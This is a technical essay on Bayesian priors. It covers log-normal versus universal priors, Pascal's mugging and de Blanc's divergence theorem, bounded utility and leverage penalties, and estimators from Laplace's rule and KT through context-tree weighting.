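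The objection is much stronger if the running time grows exponentially with the amount of data. Suppose the shortest program for the true theory has $\ell$ bits and needs $4^n$ steps to print $n$ symbols. Its weight under $S_{Kt}$ is $2^{-\ell-2n}$, far below the roughly $2^{-n}/n$ of a program that copies $n$ random bits. Unless a faster program makes the same predictions, $S_{Kt}$ will always treat the data as noise, whereas $M$ would lose at most $\ell$ bits. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would still be acceptable, since it adds only 1,000 bits of loss over a million symbols. For experiments on ever larger quantum systems, the running time could grow too fast for $S_{Kt}$ to learn the theory if no efficient classical simulation exists.

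A more modest defence is that slow hypotheses are useless to anyone who has to make predictions in time. *Efficient Induction*, a forum post, points out that this argument supports a cut-off like the one in $Q^t$, which keeps every hypothesis that runs fast enough and discards the rest. The argument gives no reason to prefer a fast program to a slightly slower one within the limit. The gradual penalty of $S_{Kt}$ does have a practical advantage, since nobody has to guess in advance how much time the true hypothesis needs. But that advantage only supports using the penalty to allocate computing time among hypotheses, and is no evidence that the true one is fast.

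## Should an unknown quantity get a log-normal prior or a universal one?

Many decisions depend on one unknown number, such as how many lives a donation will save. A universal prior can give each whole number $N$ the weight $2^{-K(N)}$, where $K(N)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $N$. Statisticians more often use a smooth curve, usually the log-normal distribution for positive quantities that range over many orders of magnitude. The two priors can assign roughly similar probabilities to ordinary values but enormously different ones to extreme values.

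### Where the log-normal curve comes from

A positive quantity $V$ has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. The usual reason to expect a log-normal distribution is that $V$ is a product. For example, the good a health programme does per dollar is roughly the number of people it reaches per dollar, times the share who would have fallen ill, times the fraction of those cases it prevents, times the years of health lost per case. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no single term dominates.

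Suppose $V$ is the product of four independent factors, each log-normal with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1, so that an error by a factor of 2.7 is typical for each. The variances of the logs add, so $\ln V$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The median of $V$ is 1, and 95% of the probability lies between 0.02 and 50. The mean of $V$ is $e^{m+s^2/2}$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln V$. Here it is about 7.4, well above the median, because rare large values pull it up.

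The argument is weakest for extreme values, because the central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution and guarantees little about the far tail. If one factor has a much heavier tail than the others, so does the product.

### Correcting a rough estimate

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for normal or log-normal priors over the value of actions. He criticizes donors who make a very rough estimate of a charity's impact, judge it as likely to be too low as too high, and then treat it as the expected value. He compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

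The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to every beer's real ones. With those numbers, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and Karnofsky notes that the site gives no reason for choosing ten over one or a hundred.

For a normal prior with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and an estimate $x$ whose error is normal with standard deviation $e$, Bayes' rule gives

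$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{m_0/s_0^2 + x/e^2}{1/s_0^2 + 1/e^2}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{1/s_0^2 + 1/e^2}.$$

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The same formula applies to the logarithms if the prior is log-normal and the error multiplies the true value by a log-normal factor. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and someone produces an estimate of 1,000.

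| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 80% | 251 | 427 |
| One order of magnitude | 50% | 32 | 119 |
| Two orders of magnitude | 20% | 4 | 33 |

It matters whether one reports the median or the mean, because only the mean is the expected value. Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on the essay, noticed that the mathematical write-up behind it had confused the two. The write-up gave the error factor a mean of 1 and its logarithm a mean of 0, which is possible only if there is no error. Srinivasan redid the calculation and found that rough estimates still deserved heavy discounts.

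The spread of the prior also matters. Another commenter, David Barry, assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, the typical cost is about $4,500 per life. If they span only one order of magnitude, it is about $260. He suggested that this difference explained a disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that recommended charities based largely on published cost-effectiveness estimates.

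### Why a larger claim can count for less

Karnofsky then applies the normal model to extravagant claims. The prior for the value of an action has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action is worth $X$, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or $2X$, so the error also has a standard deviation of $X$. The formula gives

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{0 + X/X^2}{1 + 1/X^2} = \frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

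This is 0.5 for $X = 1$, 0.099 for $X = 10$ and 0.01 for $X = 100$. Above $X = 1$, larger claims are worth less.

A donor might instead allow a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and so value the action at $0.0001X$. At $X = 100$, both methods give about 0.01. At $X = 1{,}000{,}000$, the donor's method gives 100, while the formula gives one millionth. Karnofsky concludes that a discount that looks very cautious can be far too small.

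However, the decline depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error's standard deviation stays at 10, the posterior mean is $X/101$, which keeps rising with $X$. For the log-normal case, the essay says only that the same analysis applies to logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, being wrong by a factor of two is a small error. With the prior in the table and an error of one order of magnitude, the posterior median is $\sqrt{X}$, so a claim of $10^{100}$ has a posterior median of $10^{50}$. Karnofsky's result then requires the error in orders of magnitude to grow in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude claimed.

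A measurement with a bell-shaped error may be a fair description of a wild guess, but a stranger's extravagant promise is either true or made up. For such a promise, the important question is how much prior probability lies far out in the tail.

### How fast the tails fall

For the log-normal prior with median 1 and log standard deviation 2, the probability of a value above $N$ falls roughly like $e^{-(\ln N)^2/8}$. Since $N = e^{\ln N}$ and $(\ln N)^2/8$ grows faster than $\ln N$, $N \times P(V>N)$ tends to zero. The probability of a value above a million is about 2.5 in a trillion.

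Power laws fall more slowly. Under a power law with exponent $a$, $P(V>N) = N^{-a}$ for $N \ge 1$, and the mean is finite only if $a > 1$.

Jorma Rissanen, who developed the minimum description length principle, proposed a still heavier-tailed prior for whole numbers in 1983. It comes from a code that sends the digits of $n$, preceded by the number of digits, preceded by the length of that number, and so on. The resulting weights are

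$$w(n) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{n \,\cdot\, \log_2 n \,\cdot\, \log_2\log_2 n \cdots}, \qquad c \approx 2.865,$$

where the product continues only while the factors exceed 1. The weights sum to one, but only just. Integers above a million have a total probability of about 18%, and those above $10^{100}$ still have about 14%.

| Prior | $P(V >$ a million$)$ | A million times that | $N \times P(V>N)$ as $N$ grows | Mean |
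|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Tends to 0 | 7.4 |
| Power law, $a = 2$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | Tends to 0 | 2 |
| Power law, $a = 1$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | Stays at 1 | Infinite |
| Rissanen's | 0.18 | 180,000 | Grows without limit | Infinite |
| Universal, $2^{-K(N)}$ | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine | Grows without limit | Infinite |

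The universal prior dominates Rissanen's because Rissanen's code is computable, but the universal prior isn't smooth. A typical 100-digit number has no description much shorter than its digits, so it gets a weight below $10^{-99}$. But $10^{100}$ has a short program. If that program takes 100 bits, the weight of $10^{100}$ is at least $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, so the number times its weight is at least about $10^{70}$. Larger numbers with short descriptions make this product grow without bound.

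### Pascal's mugging

The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God is to exist. *Pascal's Mugging* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

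The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated operations. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, and a fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation. The result is far larger than any quantity in physics, but a short program can specify it.

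Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is more complex than it sounds, because a full description would have to include the outside computer and the stranger's link to it. The story's weight is therefore very small. But even if that weight were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would hardly reduce the number.

*Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), uses more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts no limit on the value of further days. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having magic powers and keeping any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal can expect to gain 100 days by giving up a wallet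 worth one, so he hands it over.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is fixing the probability before he hears how large the offer is. Earlier in the dialogue he gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance for 2,000 times. If he had kept lowering the probability fast enough as the offers grew, no offer would have tempted him. Under the log-normal prior above, with one happy day as the median, a benefit of 1,000 quadrillion days has a probability of about $10^{-95}$.

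A universal prior gives no such protection. The true story and the lie each need about $K(N)$ bits to specify $N$. These bits cancel when the two are compared, so the odds that the mugger is honest hardly depend on how much he promises. Bostrom's Pascal, who gives every promise the same probability, is therefore close to following a universal prior. With a log-normal prior over $N$, a short description of the number makes only the lie more likely, while the truth becomes less likely as the number grows.

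### De Blanc's theorem

The problem arises even without a mugger. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that submits a whole number to an unknown environment and receives another in return. The agent has already tested finitely many inputs. De Blanc makes three assumptions.

- Every computable function that fits the results so far has positive probability.
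- A positive computable function of a program's position in a list of all programs gives a lower limit on its hypothesis's probability.
- The agent's utility has no bound, and its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

He proves that the expected utility of every untested input is then undefined, because the sum over hypotheses does not converge. A computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities under such a prior only if it is bounded.

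The proof uses a variant of the Busy Beaver function. Let $B(j)$ be the largest output that any of the first $j$ programs gives on the untested input, ignoring programs that never halt. The function $B$ exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, because otherwise some computable function would eventually bound $B$, and one could write a program whose output exceeded that bound.

For each $j$, we can modify the program that outputs $B(j)$ so that it repeats the known results on all tested inputs and, on any other input, searches for an output whose utility is at least $B(j)$ in absolute value. The modified program fits the data, so it has positive probability. By the second assumption, one divided by that probability is at most some computable function of $j$, which $B(j)$ exceeds infinitely often. For each such $j$, the probability times the utility has an absolute value of at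 least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

The divergence depends on the prior as well as on unbounded utility. Suppose the utility of a series of fair coin tosses is the number of heads before the first tail. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is exactly 1 because the probability halves with each additional head. Under the universal prior, a run of exactly $n$ heads has a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, and the expected utility is infinite.

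The weights $2^{-K}$ satisfy de Blanc's second assumption, because a program's length sets a lower bound on the weight of what it computes. A log-normal prior over the outputs does not satisfy it, because it penalises large outputs, and no computable function of a program's length limits how large its output can be.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly. If a computation can find perceptions with arbitrarily high guaranteed utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it can also find arbitrarily bad ones, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. He considers his most questionable assumption to be that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about perceiving your family rather than about the family itself. If utility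 depended on the outside world instead, whether expected utility converges would depend on the particular utility function.

### Smaller classes and bounded utility

De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem, including an uncomputable utility function that grows slowly enough. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility, though such a utility function hardly describes what anyone wants.

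Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses or penalise those that take more computation. Under the speed prior $S_{Kt}$, a program that simulates $N$ people needs at least $N$ steps if each person takes at least one. Its weight times $N$ is then at most $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and by the Kraft inequality these products add up to at most 1. The method fails if a program can affect utility just by writing down a large number, because printing $10^{100}$ takes only a few hundred steps. Yudkowsky calls a penalty on computation "a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He points out that such a penalty would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

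De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy is to bound the utility function. If utility always lies between two fixed limits, every expected utility is finite. The drawback is that a bound can make an agent reject a high chance of saving far more people. Suppose the utility of saving $n$ lives is $n/(n+1000)$, which never reaches 1. Saving 9,000 people for certain has a utility of 0.9. An 89% chance of saving any larger number, even everyone who will ever live, has an expected utility below 0.89, so the agent turns it down.

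Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Any way of ranking gambles must sometimes refuse a tiny extra risk for an enormously greater prize, or accept a near-certain loss of something excellent for a tiny chance of something vastly better, or rank options in a circle. Bounded utility leads to the first of these.

A bound on utility doesn't stop the mugger by itself either. If Bostrom's Pascal valued happy days equally up to a limit of 1,000 quadrillion, every expected utility would be finite and he would still hand over his wallet. The bound has to be low compared with one divided by the probability of the mugger's story, so somebody has to choose it with such stories in mind.

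A bounded utility function may also leave an agent without a best policy. For example, a button might give utility $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first presses it at time $t$, and 0 if the agent never presses it. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes such cases for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with a universal prior, by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that very late events can change utility only slightly.

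### Penalties for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to lower the probability itself. If $N$ people exist, only a few of them can decide the fate of all the others. Someone who doesn't know which person they are should therefore assign a probability of about $1/N$ to being one of those few. This "leverage penalty" cancels the factor of $N$ in the stakes.

By itself, the penalty isn't enough, because every possible $N$ would contribute about one life to the expected value and the sum would still diverge. With a penalty for complexity as well, the total is

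$$\sum_N 2^{-K(N)} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \cdot N = \sum_N 2^{-K(N)} \le 1.$$

The value of paying the mugger then depends on his evidence and no longer on how many arrows he uses. Suppose he tears open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is honest. The expected number of lives saved rises by up to a factor of a billion. The victim should then pay, which seems reasonable, though it is strange to do so while still giving the story a probability of only about $10^9/N$.

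The penalty is compatible with ordinary beliefs about our place in the universe. Suppose the reachable universe could support $10^{80}$ lives, and the $10^{11}$ people who have lived so far can affect whether it does. The penalty assigns a prior of about $10^{-69}$ to being one of those early people. Overcoming this takes about 229 bits of evidence, and a few minutes of looking around provides far more. For the same reason, the penalty does not easily answer *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, in which the mugger sits in a pub and asks for a pint, appealing to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute but realistic chance that everyday actions affect it.

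With larger numbers, the penalty becomes dogmatic. If a simple new theory of physics allowed our descendants to number $10^{10^{100}}$, its prior would be so low that no experiment could make it credible. Hanson's reasoning also needs a change to cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. We would have to count days instead of people, and argue that few days in such a long life could be the one that determines the whole life.

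### Is the thin tail justified?

The log-normal prior also deals with Pascal's mugging by lowering the probability of the mugger's claim, but much more sharply. It isn't supported by a counting argument like Hanson's. Karnofsky bases it on experience of what actions usually achieve, but he also writes that too weak a prior leads to absurd results such as Pascal's mugging and that strengthening it "fixes these problems". That second reason looks like choosing the beliefs to suit the decision.

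Arguing that a preference for simple hypotheses has no independent proof either would be a poor defence of any particular thin-tailed prior, since many others would protect someone's money equally well.

Ordinary experience doesn't turn a universal prior into a log-normal one, because it doesn't remove the heavy tail. If one action in a million has a value drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, someone who watches 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of seeing none of them. De Blanc's theorem is more general, because it holds after any finite number of observations.

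Even slight doubt that the log-normal is the right curve brings the problem back. If 99.99% of the prior goes on the log-normal and 0.01% on Rissanen's, the probability of a value above a million rises from 2.5 in a trillion to about 18 in a million, and the mean becomes infinite. Doubt about the spread alone can be enough. If the variance of $\ln V$ is unknown and has an exponential distribution with a mean of 4, the value used above, averaging over it turns the log-normal tail into a power law, $P(V>N) = \tfrac{1}{2}N^{-0.71}$, which also has an infinite mean.

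A reasoner could refuse to allow any such doubt, but then hardly any evidence could change its belief. A century of sensory input at a million bits per second comes to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Even if the only rival explanation were random noise, that much data could not make a value of more than about 57 million digits credible under the log-normal prior, so in practice the prior rules out such values as permanently as a prior of zero would.

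In the comments on the essay, Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, accepted a roughly log-normal prior for health programmes but rejected it for Pascal's mugging. He called it only an approximation even for health programmes, because some do net harm and others save as much money as they cost, which makes their benefit per dollar unlimited. Karnofsky replied that he found the log-normal prior more reasonable for extreme cases than Ord did, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on it. He had also written that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal framework.

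Ord's division seems right. Discounting rough estimates of charities doesn't require an exact tail, because charities can be compared with one another and the relevant values lie within a few standard deviations of the median. A log-normal prior is sensible there, and a universal prior would only add an arbitrary reference machine and an infinite mean. For the mugger's offer, the answer depends almost entirely on a part of the tail that no data have tested. A universal prior is no better there, since it gives no ranking of the options when utility is unbounded. Someone who wants to refuse has to defend a limit on utility or on the hypotheses, and calling the prior log-normal only makes that choice implicitly, through the shape of the tail.

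## Which priors can be written down and computed exactly?

A prior is concrete if its definition is complete enough for anyone to calculate its probabilities. "Concrete prior" is a description, not an established name, and it is unrelated to *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which describes a smooth substitute for discrete random variables in machine learning.

A computable prior may still take too long to compute to be useful. For example, the known method for computing the speed prior $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. Lopez-Wild proves that if a program lists beginnings of sequences at increasing levels of surprise, some computable prior gives the $n$-th level a total probability of at most $2^{-n}$. This could help someone who knows only what would surprise them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the prior can be computed quickly.

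Some priors can be computed with only a few arithmetic operations per symbol, but they cover far fewer hypotheses than the universal prior $M$. Putnam's argument implies that every computable predictor never stops making errors on some computable sequence, and for simple priors we can say which regularities the predictors based on them cannot learn.

### Estimating an unknown frequency

The simplest useful class assumes that each symbol is a 1 with the same unknown probability $\theta$, independently of the others. A sequence with $a$ zeros and $b$ ones then has probability $\theta^b(1-\theta)^a$. Under a uniform prior on $\theta$, the Bayesian mixture is

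$$\int_0^1 \theta^b(1-\theta)^a\,d\theta = \frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

To get the probability that the next symbol is 1, we divide the value for $b+1$ ones by the value for $b$ ones. The result is Laplace's rule, $(b+1)/(a+b+2)$, which is the fraction of 1s in the data after adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, published in 1981, adds half a symbol of each kind instead, so the probability of a 1 is

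$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

This rule follows from a prior density proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which is higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle. After ten ones in a row, KT gives the next 1 a probability of 95.5%, compared with 91.7% for Laplace's rule. With $m$ possible symbols, KT adds half an observation of each, so the denominator after $n$ symbols is $n + m/2$.

The main reason to prefer KT is its worst-case regret. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, prove that on any sequence of $n$ symbols, KT's regret against the $\theta$ that best fits the whole sequence is at most $\frac12\log_2 n + 1$ bits. Laplace's rule has no bound of this form. For 1,000 symbols the bound is 5.98 bits, and the actual regrets are as follows.

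| Sequence of 1,000 symbols | Laplace | KT |
|---|---|---|
| All ones | 9.97 bits | 5.81 bits |
| 500 zeros and 500 ones | 4.66 bits | 5.31 bits |

Laplace's rule is slightly better on balanced data and much worse on uniform data.

KT does not solve Laplace's problem with universal generalisations. In the million-ravens example, it raises the probability that all are black from about 0.1% to about 3%, but like Laplace's rule, it gives zero probability to an endless run of black ravens.

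### Adding point masses

Zabell (1989) recounts that the philosopher C. D. Broad's analysis of this problem looked like a serious setback to justifying induction by probability. It helped prompt the early work of Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who gave the generalisation its own share of the prior probability. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote Jeffreys's complaint that Laplace's modest confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

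With the half-and-half prior from the raven example, the probability of another success after $n$ successes is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+3}{n+2}.$$

Wagenmakers and colleagues trace this formula to a rule Haldane proposed in 1932. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) suggests a slightly different way of adding the point mass.

A symmetric version puts a quarter of the prior on $\theta = 0$, a quarter on $\theta = 1$ and spreads the remaining half evenly. Ten successes rule out $\theta = 0$. They have probability 1 under $\theta = 1$ and 1/11 under the uniform part, so the posterior for $\theta = 1$ is

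$$\frac{\frac14}{\frac14 + \frac12\cdot\frac1{11}} = \frac{11}{13} \approx 0.846.$$

The next success has a probability of $\frac{11}{13} + \frac{2}{13}\cdot\frac{11}{12} \approx 0.987$.

| Data | Posterior for $\theta = 1$ | Next success, mixture | Next success, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ten successes | 84.6% | 0.987 | 0.917 |
| Ten successes, then a failure | 0% | 0.846 | 0.846 |

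A single failure eliminates $\theta = 1$ and leaves only the uniform part, so from then on the mixture makes exactly the same predictions as Laplace's rule. After ten successes the mixture has lost 1.76 bits and Laplace's rule 3.46. A failure on the next trial adds 6.29 bits to the mixture's loss and 3.58 to that of Laplace's rule. The mixture is then exactly one bit behind, as it is on every sequence that contains both symbols, because the uniform part had a prior weight of 1/2. This is a small loss in exchange for being able to give positive probability to an exact law such as $\theta = 1$.

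The drawback is that a success mistakenly recorded as a failure eliminates the point mass at 1, just as a real failure would. Someone who expects recording errors should replace "always succeeds" with "succeeds except when the record is wrong" by putting the extra weight slightly below 1.

### A richer mixture

The forum post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes three objections to the uniform prior. The prior gives $\theta$ the same chance of lying between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed and few have a success rate near 0.3456. It also gives zero probability to deterministic processes and to simple fractions such as 1/2 and 5/6. The post proposes a mixture of four parts.

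| Part | Default weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-normal, $\sigma = 5$ | 0.3 | Very small and very large frequencies |
| Point masses at 0 and 1, equally | 0.1 | Deterministic processes |
| Fractions $m/(m+n)$, with weights proportional to $(mn)^{-2}$ | 0.3 | Simple ratios |
| Uniform | 0.3 | Everything else |

Under the logistic-normal part, the logarithm of the odds $\theta/(1-\theta)$ is normally distributed, much as the logarithm of a magnitude is under a log-normal prior. With $\sigma = 5$, the middle 95% of the prior runs from odds of about 1 to 18,000 to odds of about 18,000 to 1. The fractions use whole numbers $m$ and $n$ up to 100. The pair (1, 1), for 1/2, gets 25 times the weight of the pair (5, 1), for 5/6.

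The post reports that after twelve successes, the probability of another is about 98% under the mixture, compared with 13/14, or about 93%, under Laplace's rule. The gap is wider for predictions far ahead. The probability of a quadrillion further successes is about 30% under the mixture, nearly all of it from the point mass at 1, and about $10^{-14}$ under Laplace's rule.

A commenter objected that with plenty of data the prior hardly matters. The post's author agreed for more than about 1,000 observations, but replied that it matters for fewer than about 15 and for predictions far beyond the data. Both are right, and the regret bound shows that the exact weights matter little. If a part of the mixture has weight 0.3, the mixture's total log loss is at most 1.74 bits higher than that part's loss on its own. Changing the weight to 0.2 raises that limit by only 0.58 bits, but leaving the part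 out altogether can increase the loss by far more.

The author bases the weights on intuition about how often each kind of process occurs. In a comment on the original post, the author calls the Solomonoff prior the best but intractable. This mixture resembles the Solomonoff prior only in favouring a few short descriptions of $\theta$. The logistic-normal part has no closed formula, so it requires numerical integration.

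### From frequencies to context trees

All these priors depend only on the counts, so they treat 01010101 like any other arrangement of four zeros and four ones. A context tree removes this limitation by letting the probability of the next symbol depend on the most recent ones.

Willems and colleagues give an example with three contexts. After a 1, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.1. After a 0, the probability of a 1 also depends on the symbol before that 0. It is 0.3 if the last two symbols were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. The tree's root is the empty context, each branch adds an earlier symbol, and each leaf has its own value of $\theta$.

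A model that looks back only as far as necessary needs fewer parameters. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Bayesian context trees* with three symbols and a memory of up to five. A full table of probabilities would have 486 parameters, while their tree, with 13 leaves, has only 26.

In practice nobody knows the right tree, so context-tree weighting (CTW) mixes over every tree up to a chosen depth $D$, using the KT estimator at each leaf. There are 677 binary trees of depth at most four and about $2 \times 10^{45}$ of depth at most eight.

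A tree's prior weight is $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the number of binary digits in its code. To write the code, we start at the root, write 1 if a node splits and 0 if it is a leaf, and then do the same for the two nodes below any split. Nodes at depth $D$ cannot split, so they need no digit. With $D = 3$, the code for the three contexts above is 11000, because the root splits, the node for 0 splits, and the nodes for 00, 10 and 1 are leaves. The tree's prior weight is therefore $2^{-5} = 1/32$.

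We could also generate a tree by tossing a fair coin at each node above depth $D$ to decide whether it splits. This gives the same weights, so they sum to exactly one.

### Summing over all trees at once

Each node $s$ keeps count of the zeros and ones that have followed its context. Let $K_s$ be the probability that KT gives to those symbols. The probability of the data under a tree is the product of $K_s$ over the leaves, because each symbol belongs to exactly one leaf. Adding up $2 \times 10^{45}$ such products is hopeless, but CTW gets the same total from a recursion:

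$$P_s = \begin{cases} K_s & \text{at depth } D,\\[2pt] \tfrac12 K_s + \tfrac12 P_{0s}P_{1s} & \text{above depth } D. \end{cases}$$

The first term is the case in which $s$ is a leaf. In the second, $s$ splits into the contexts $0s$ and $1s$, each with a 0 or 1 added on the left as the earlier symbol. The coin tosses below $0s$ are independent of those below $1s$, so the sum over all pairs of subtrees equals the product of two separate sums. This is the ordinary rule for multiplying out brackets. For $D = 2$, the value at the root is

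$$\tfrac12 K_{\text{root}} + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 K_0 + \tfrac12 K_{00}K_{10}\right)\left(\tfrac12 K_1 + \tfrac12 K_{01}K_{11}\right).$$

Multiplying out gives five terms, one for each possible tree. The tree with no split has weight 1/2 and the other four have weight 1/8 each. The same argument works at every level, so by induction the root holds the exact mixture over all trees and all values of their parameters.

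The smallest interesting case is $D = 1$ with the data 01010101, preceded by a 1. There are two trees, one that ignores the past and one that splits on the last symbol, each with prior weight 1/2.

| Node | Zeros | Ones | KT probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 4 | 4 | 0.00107 |
| After a 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2734 |
| After a 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2734 |

The split tree assigns the data a probability of $0.2734^2 \approx 0.0748$, about 70 times that of the tree without a split. The mixture assigns it $\frac12(0.00107 + 0.0748) \approx 0.0379$, and the split tree has a posterior probability of 98.6%. The last symbol was a 1, so the probability that the next symbol is a 0 is $4.5/5 = 0.9$ under the split tree and 0.5 under the tree without a split. The mixture gives 0.894, while Laplace's rule and KT alone still give 0.5.

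### Cost and regret

A new symbol changes the counts only at nodes whose context matches the symbols just before it. There is one such node at each depth, so CTW updates $D+1$ nodes per symbol, working from the deepest up to the root. At depth eight, updating nine nodes per symbol keeps the mixture over $2 \times 10^{45}$ trees exact. Storage grows at most in proportion to the length of the data and never exceeds $2^{D+1}-1$ nodes. Willems and colleagues note, however, that the probabilities need more and more digits to keep the arithmetic exact.

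The recursion also gives the exact posterior of any single tree. We multiply its prior weight by the KT probabilities at its leaves and divide by the value at the root. Kontoyiannis and colleagues find the most probable tree by replacing the sum at each node with the larger of its two terms. They ran their methods on a neural recording of about four million symbols, with memories of up to 1,500 symbols.

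The recommended prior makes splits less likely for larger alphabets, because each split creates more leaves. With the four letters of DNA, a node stays a leaf with probability 7/8. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) uses KT leaves and the CTW recursion for alphabets of any finite size.

The regret bound combines the cost of finding the tree with the cost of learning its parameters. Against a tree with $k$ leaves and a code of $\Gamma$ bits, whatever values its parameters take, CTW's regret on $n \ge k$ symbols is at most

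$$\Gamma + \frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{k} + k.$$

The first term is $-\log_2$ of the prior weight, and the rest is the KT bound for $k$ leaves that share the data evenly, which is the worst case. For the tree with three contexts, the total is about 35 bits after a million symbols. Willems and colleagues show that the growth rate matches a lower bound Rissanen proved in 1984, so no method can do substantially better on this class.

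KT leaves have a weakness on deterministic patterns. On the alternating sequence, the depth-one mixture loses 11.6 bits over 1,000 symbols and 21.6 over a million, and the loss keeps growing slowly. The recursion uses only one number from each node, so we can replace KT there with the mixture with point masses. Each of the two leaves then gives its whole sequence of symbols a probability of at least 1/4, however long it is, and the split has a weight of 1/2, so the total loss on the alternating sequence never exceeds $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$ bits.

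### Sharpening an ordinary prior

Point masses and tree codes build in a preference for simplicity case by case. Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, proposes a general adjustment. It multiplies the prior $P(\theta)$ by a factor that falls with the entropy $S(f_\theta)$ of the data distribution $f_\theta$:

$$P^\sharp(\theta) \propto P(\theta)\,e^{-\kappa S(f_\theta)}, \qquad S(f) = -\sum_x f(x)\ln f(x).$$

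Entropy measures how unpredictable an observation is to someone who knows $\theta$. Bickel argues that a process with many possible outcomes usually takes more coincidences to construct. His example is a box in which a random mechanism makes shapes until one resembles a regular die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. A prior of 20% for each die doesn't reflect how much harder the 20-sided die is to make. With $\kappa = 1$, the sharpened probability is inversely proportional to the number of sides.

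| Sides | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sharpened prior | 37.0% | 24.7% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

Three conditions lead to the exponential form. First, among uniform data distributions that start with equal priors, those with fewer outcomes must end up more probable. Second, sharpening before seeing the data must give the same result as sharpening afterwards. Third, independent quantities must remain independent. These conditions do not determine $\kappa$, which Bickel sets to 1 using an idealised model of how the process came to exist.

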